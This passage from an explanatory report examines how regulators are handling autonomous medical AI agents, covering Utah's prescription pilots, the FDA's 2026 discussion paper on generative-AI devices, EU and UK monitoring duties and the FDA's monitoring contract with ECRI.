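On October 5, 2026, Utah announced three more pilots without waiting for the outside review. They cover first prescriptions for acne, prescription refills and care plans for pelvic floor therapy (ASCO AI in Oncology, *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions*, 2026). All three could eventually run without human review (Vaidya, *Utah approves slew of health AI pilots for drug management, women's health*, 2026). The acne pilot, from Nolla Health, goes further than Doctronic's because its agent chooses a treatment that no clinician has previously prescribed for the patient. It has three stages of physician review (Bruce, *Utah approves 1st AI pilot to issue initial prescriptions*, 2026).

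The expansion also responds to one of Mello's criticisms, that the state had planned no independent evaluation. *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reports that the new programme includes outside evaluators. The state has also signed contracts with University of Utah Health, Intermountain Health and several companies to test tools and report back, according to KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026). Hospitals could compare an agent's decisions with a patient's full record, a comparison missing from Doctronic's published results.

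On November 24 the Office published draft language for a law on clinical AI. Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026) describes the draft's three classes of system. An assistive system takes no clinical action until a licensed provider decides, a directive system acts under a written protocol and a provider reviews the action afterward, and an integrated autonomous system diagnoses, treats or prescribes without meaningful review. The classes closely match the three phases in Schedule B, so Doctronic's agent could move through all three without any change to its software.

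## The FDA's 2026 discussion paper: evidence before approval and monitoring after it

Utah could waive its own licensing rules for Doctronic's agent, but not federal law on medical devices, which the FDA enforces. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*, the FDA assesses a device at one point in time and expects it to stay largely the same. The FDA generally requires a further submission if the device has to change later. This approach suits a blood-pressure cuff better than an agent whose base model, instructions and medical sources may all change within a year.

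On August 18, 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, and invited comments until October 19. The paper is neither draft nor final guidance, and it proposes no change of policy. It leaves open whether the FDA already has the legal power to do what the paper describes.

Vendors have nothing new to comply with yet. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026), a law firm's briefing, suggests that formal policy could be months or years away. The FDA issued its first discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and an action plan in 2021, but the key guidance came years later. *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year* (Taylor, 2026) reports that AI guidance is among the agency's priorities for the 2027 fiscal year.

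### Which medical agents count as devices

The FDA regulates what a product does, whatever model it is built on. Several kinds of medical agent fall outside device law or outside its enforcement:

| What the agent does | Likely position |
|---|---|
| Writes up visits or contacts patients to arrange care | May not be a device |
| Logs weight or reminds patients to take medicine | The FDA often expects no application or registration |
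| Advises a clinician who can check the basis for the advice | Can be exempt as decision support |
| Advises patients on their own treatment | The decision-support exemption does not apply, because it covers only professionals |

The Bipartisan Policy Center (2025) gives weight logs and medication reminders as examples of "enforcement discretion", in which the FDA chooses not to apply its requirements. Covington's lawyers complain that the discussion paper doesn't settle which generative AI products are devices.

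One agent can also fall into several rows. The blood-pressure agent is doing office work when it books a nurse's call, but it is probably acting as a device when it tells a dizzy patient whether to take her tablet. A prompt edit could move a product from one row to another. If the vendor of a reminder app added the line "If the patient asks whether to skip a dose, advise her", the app would start giving treatment advice without any new code.

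Accounts differ on whether the FDA has cleared a generative AI device. MedTech Dive reports that no device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way. Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) cites UpDoc, a conversational product that the FDA cleared on December 23, 2025. Innolitics, a consultancy that helps companies win clearance, says UpDoc's language model handles the conversation while a fixed protocol makes the decisions. That division may be why others do not count it.

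### The two-axis risk scheme

The FDA proposes to judge each function by how independently it acts and how much harm a wrong output could cause if someone relied on it. The scale for independence has four levels, shown here with invented examples from the blood-pressure agent.

| Activity | Example |
|---|---|
| Non-directive information | "Dizziness is a known effect of these medicines." |
| Action-directing information | "Do not take tonight's tablet." |
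| Action under a clinician's supervision | Drafts a lower dose for a nurse to approve |
| Fully autonomous action | Lowers the dose and tells the pharmacy |

The second scale runs from limited to severe. According to Innolitics, the FDA places advice to use hydrocortisone cream on poison ivy low on the grid and advice on whether chest pain needs emergency care high on it, although both only provide information. Likewise, autonomously prescribing antibiotics for confirmed strep throat is less risky than autonomously starting clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke.

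Adding "talk to your doctor" would not make an instruction less directive. The FDA is also considering whether tools for patients carry more risk because patients are less able to check an answer, and it notes that a conversation may begin with general information and end with instructions. Hall Render's *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (2026) describes the agency's concern that sending too few patients for care delays treatment, while sending too many causes anxiety, wastes resources and eventually reduces trust. The vendor that told its agent not to alert nurses about past symptoms was trying to avoid sending too many patients for care, but the change caused the agent to send too few.

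The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (October 2026) supports the two scales but asks for objective criteria and worked examples. Without them, two companies could place similar products differently, and a small difference in placement could change costs a lot. The Chamber, whose members include device makers and base-model providers, also argues that a tool should not count as riskier merely because patients use it. That is fair for a tool that prepares questions for a future visit, but the evidence favours the FDA on advice that patients act on alone, because participants in Bean and colleagues' experiment often missed the right answer even when the chatbot gave it.

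### Competency assessment before release

The FDA is considering a two-stage assessment for generative AI devices, similar to how medical schools assess students. A school cannot test a student on every patient she might meet, so it tests her knowledge and then watches her work. The first stage for devices, benchmarking, tests them on many standard cases without involving patients' care. Innolitics lists ten areas the FDA might test, and the examples here are again invented.

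| Area | Possible test of the blood-pressure agent |
|---|---|
| Recognising danger | The patient first mentions chest pain in her fourth message |
| Staying within its role | She presses the agent to raise her dose |
| Handling uncertainty | US and European guidelines disagree about her treatment |
| Clinical knowledge | She asks about the treatment threshold that changed in August 2025 |
| Gathering information | She writes only "I feel odd" |
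| Calculation | She reports a reading of 1340/84 |
| Communication | She does not know the word "hypertension" |
| Consistency | She sends the same question in ten different wordings |
| Differences between groups | She describes her symptoms in dialect |
| Planning and use of tools | Her record comes back with an empty medicine list |

Manufacturers would test the finished product as patients will use it, not the base model alone. The test would cover the template, guideline library and tools, so an edit to any of them could make the result out of date. Manufacturers would set passing marks beforehand, and any person or LLM judge grading the answers would have to be independent of both the manufacturer and the model's developer. The FDA also warns that a public benchmark may have been in a model's training data, may have become too easy or may not represent real patients.

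Lenz (2026) notes in *Regulating a Moving Target* that a benchmark measures performance on a particular date. The comparison with doctors is weakest here, because a hosted model can change within a month and keep the same name, while a doctor who passes an exam in June is still the same doctor in July.

The second stage, clinical confirmation, checks whether the device works in conditions closer to real care. The FDA describes five approaches, in increasing order of rigour and exposure of patients:

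1. The manufacturer runs the device on inputs from past patients.
2. In "shadow deployment", the device receives live cases, but its outputs don't affect care.
3. Trained actors play patients and talk to the device.
4. Clinicians judge the device's outputs on real cases.
5. Researchers run a prospective study, in some cases a randomised trial.

The FDA would match the approach to the risk and would not require a prospective study for every device. Unlike testing on past cases, shadow deployment runs an agent on the clinic's current messages and actual record system, so it would reveal a renamed medicines field. Actors could test whether the agent asks the right questions. The agency also invites the use of software-generated "virtual patients" in benchmarking, but Bean and colleagues' results are a reason for caution, since their simulated patients made better choices than people did.

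When a question has no single right answer, the manufacturer might compare the device with a panel of clinicians or with a median clinician. Digital Health Insights points out that it is unclear how an average-clinician standard would fit with legal liability for harm. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the word "competency", which it thinks implies a general ability like a person's. It would prefer tests of specific tasks, such as recognising when to escalate, and a statement of where the system is unreliable.

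Lenz considers the two stages mostly new names for the verification and validation that device makers already do. Her more basic criticism is that the paper does not discuss how a manufacturer would write a statement of what a device must do when its outputs are open-ended. She thinks passing marks should come from such a statement. Without one, an agreement can end up like Utah's with Doctronic, which lists measures but no passing marks.

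### Less evidence before release in exchange for more monitoring

The FDA describes three kinds of monitoring for devices already in use. A manufacturer could repeat the benchmark periodically and compare the results with the original passing marks. Independent clinicians could review samples of real inputs and outputs. The manufacturer could also track signs of degradation, perhaps with software agents supervising the device. A repeated benchmark, like any reference set, would miss changes in patients' messages, so it could not replace the clinicians' review.

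The agency then asks whether it should "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a device's benefits and risks if the manufacturer monitors it more closely afterwards. Innolitics proposed this trade-off at an FDA advisory meeting in November 2024. It argues that a study before release measures one version on one group of patients, often months before launch, and that a small company may run out of money before it sells anything. Monitoring can find failures that nobody predicted, and it continues after the model changes. Innolitics sells this kind of work to device makers, but the argument about changing versions does not depend on that.

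One argument against relying on monitoring after approval is that patients use the device before monitoring finds a fault. If clinicians read a random 1 in 20 of an agent's replies after it has sent them, each serious error has a 1-in-20 chance of being read, so the first one they find is, on average, the twentieth the agent has made. A safer agent takes longer to make 20 serious errors, but clinicians can lower that average only by reading a larger share of the replies. Testing before release harms nobody, but it needs thousands of cases to rule out rare errors.

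The evidence before release is already thin, so the FDA would be starting from a low level if it asked for less. More than 96% of AI devices reach the US market through the 510(k) process, according to 24x7's *AHA Urges FDA Adopt Risk-Based Oversight AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In this process, the manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. Lunde found peer-reviewed publications for only 12 of the 1,357 devices in his search, and 62% of the studies were observational.

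Innolitics weakens its own case by also saying that any serious manufacturer will monitor its product anyway. If so, the FDA would give up evidence in return for something that careful companies already do. It could gain by legally requiring the other companies to monitor too, provided it could enforce the requirement. A product built on a rented base model needs monitoring however good the first study was. A sensible exchange might therefore allow less evidence only for functions with limited consequences, and have a clinician approve every reply at first.

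The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and they give conflicting advice. *How should the FDA regulate generative AI in medtech?* (Reuter, 2026) reports that they came from patients, care providers and device companies. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce wants requirements to rise gradually with risk and to take account of a company's controls after release, which leaves room for exchanging some evidence before approval for monitoring after it. *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices* (Vaidya, 2026) reports that groups representing care providers want technology companies to be responsible for safety and performance, because they consider the makers best equipped to evaluate their tools. An exchange that left hospitals to gather the missing evidence would instead shift that responsibility to care providers.

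In practice, neither the vendor nor the clinic can monitor the agent alone. The clinic cannot inspect the base model, and the vendor, which can test it, may never learn of problems the clinic may know about, such as a patient fainting.

In response to an earlier FDA request, the American Hospital Association suggested that detailed monitoring plans could speed up clearance, according to 24x7. AdvaMed, which represents device makers, responded to the same request by opposing new universal monitoring rules and wanted the FDA to rely on existing quality requirements, according to Healthcare Dive.

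Lawyers and regulatory specialists doubt that the FDA could simply adopt the exchange. Arnold & Porter's *FDA Seeks Public Feedback on Regulatory Approach for Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) leaves open whether new legislation is needed. Lenz thinks the ideas for testing before release fit existing processes, but those for monitoring may need new powers. She also notes that the agency's guidance on some types of application already allows data collected after release to be used to resolve remaining questions about effectiveness, but in her experience the FDA has been reluctant to use that option. Her impression is not based on a count of decisions, but it suggests that formal permission alone would not be enough for the FDA to adopt the exchange.

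### Predetermined change control plans, step by step

A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get approval for future changes along with the device itself. The FDA accepted the first ones as early as 2020, years before Congress expressly authorised them. Innolitics describes the idea as "test-driven development, but you're getting your tests pre-approved." It works as follows:

1. The manufacturer describes each change it expects to make.
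2. It sets out how it will make and test each change, the results that would count as a pass, and how it will release the update and inform users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of the changes, separately and together.
4. The FDA reviews the plan as part of the application for the device.
5. When the manufacturer later makes one of the changes, it runs the agreed tests. If the change passes, the manufacturer documents the results and releases it without a new application. A change outside the plan may need one.

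Suppose the blood-pressure agent has such a plan. The vendor wants to limit replies to 120 words, and some months later the provider replaces the base model.

| Step | Word limit in the template | Provider's new base model |
|---|---|---|
| Describe the change | The vendor can write out the exact line | The model may not exist when the vendor writes the plan |
| Choose the tests | Include replies that must say when to call an ambulance | Guess which behaviour might change |
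| Assess the risk | Short replies may omit warnings | Mostly unknown |
| Test before patients are affected | Yes | Only if the provider gives notice |
| If the tests fail | Keep the old template | The old model may no longer be available |

The plan suits the word limit well because the vendor controls the change, can test it on urgent cases and can abandon it. For a new base model, the vendor can specify what the agent must still do but not how the model will differ.

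Write the agent as f = (m, c), where m is the base model and c is everything the vendor controls, such as the template and the library. For a template edit, the vendor knows both the old c and the new c′. For a provider update, it doesn't know the new model m′ in advance. It can only promise to use m′ if

score_k(m′, c) ≥ q_k for every group k of test cases

where q_k is the passing mark for that group. Many different models could meet this condition and still behave differently on messages outside the test. A new model might pass every case that contains the word "fainted" and fail the patient who writes that everything went black. More cases would narrow the gap without closing it, because the provider designs its model for millions of other uses and has no reason to preserve the behaviour this agent needs.

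Lenz explains that under the FDA's quality rules, a design change triggers new verification after release. When the provider changes the model without announcing it, the vendor has made no design change, so nothing prompts it to run the tests. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether repeating a performance test every night would be enough to catch such a change. The agency is now asking the public how manufacturers should detect and evaluate these updates.

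Arnold & Porter says the options under consideration range from a note in the manufacturer's own quality records to FDA authorisation before a change takes effect. Prior authorisation would be hard to combine with current model retirement schedules. The FDA usually aims to decide on a 510(k) application within 90 days of its own review time, and Anthropic gave 61 days' notice before retiring Claude Sonnet 4.5. A vendor in that position would have to prepare a successor long before the announcement, negotiate a longer notice period, run its own copy of an open-weight model, or switch the agent off.

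### Master files for base models

A device maker usually knows little about how a provider trained its model, and the provider may not want to tell its customers. The FDA therefore suggests a voluntary "Foundation Model Device Master File", through which the provider would give the agency confidential information. Device makers could refer to the file in their applications with the provider's permission. According to Innolitics, the FDA would like the file to cover the model's architecture, the origin of its training data, known failures in healthcare, results for different groups of people, safeguards and commitments to notify customers of updates.

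Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that a file would not count as approval of the model for any medical use, and that the device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. One file could support many applications and might help the FDA find every device affected by a fault in a shared base model.

The commitment to give notice would matter most for drift, but filing it confidentially with the FDA would not alert the vendor that has to rerun its tests, so the vendor would need the same commitment in its contract. The commitment would have to cover serving software and safety filters as well as the model's weights. The FDA acknowledges that providers have "limited incentive to disclose" and asks what would make the files useful. Innolitics suggests that a provider could use its file to attract medical customers. That might work for providers that want the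 medical market, but the largest may not consider a file worth the trouble.

### Monitoring duties in the EU and the UK

The European Union already requires monitoring of anything that counts as a medical device. Its Medical Device Regulation requires manufacturers to collect data on a device throughout its life, act on what they find and report serious incidents, normally within 15 days. For high-risk AI, the EU's AI Act also requires manufacturers to gather and analyse performance data systematically (Article 72) and organisations that use the system to monitor it (Article 26).

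These additional duties did not yet apply to AI in medical devices in December 2026. The Act originally set them to start in August 2027, and in November 2025 the European Commission proposed allowing up to another year. A month later it proposed that most of the high-risk rules should no longer apply directly to medical devices.

The AI Act also has counterparts to two of the FDA's ideas. A manufacturer can make changes without a new assessment if it specified them at the first one, much as under an American change control plan. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models have also had to give technical information to companies that build on those models, whereas the FDA's master file would be voluntary. The Act requires developers to keep that information up to date, but it sets no notice period for changing a model.

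Great Britain has had stronger monitoring rules for medical devices since June 2025. Manufacturers must have a surveillance plan and report serious incidents, again normally within 15 days, whether or not the device contains AI. The regulator, the MHRA, has relied more on advice and supervised trials than on separate legislation for AI. Its expert group's paper on drift is not binding, but it is more specific than the FDA's discussion paper about what a manufacturer should do when performance falls, and it includes warning and action thresholds set in advance. The general duties in both the EU and Britain cover harm caused by a silent base-model update, but neither set of rules prescribes a way to detect such an update.

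### The FDA's contract with ECRI

The FDA is also paying for its own monitoring while it considers what to require of manufacturers. Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA to track how AI* (2026) reported on November 18 that ECRI, a US nonprofit that investigates safety problems in healthcare, would work with the agency to track AI devices in hospitals. ECRI (2026) formally announced the contract on December 3. Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, says that the FDA has authorised more than 1,600 AI devices and that regulators have had no central way to track how they perform after release.

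In August, ECRI (2026) expanded its reporting network to capture and investigate errors involving AI, and called for more data on them. The network depends on someone noticing an error. The new contract could go beyond reported errors if hospitals measured performance routinely.

Whether it will is still unknown. In November ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop the framework for evaluating devices, so the measures and thresholds for action had not been settled. Its value for detecting drift will depend on whether hospitals record which model and prompt versions produced each output. Without those records, ECRI might see performance fall at several hospitals on the same day and be unable to trace it to a provider update. The contract concerns AI-enabled medical devices, so it may not reach agents outside device law, including some that patients use every day.

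Marcus Schabacker of ECRI advised hospitals to decide, when they buy a device, how they will detect its failures and who can take it offline. Hospitals can make both decisions without waiting for the FDA.
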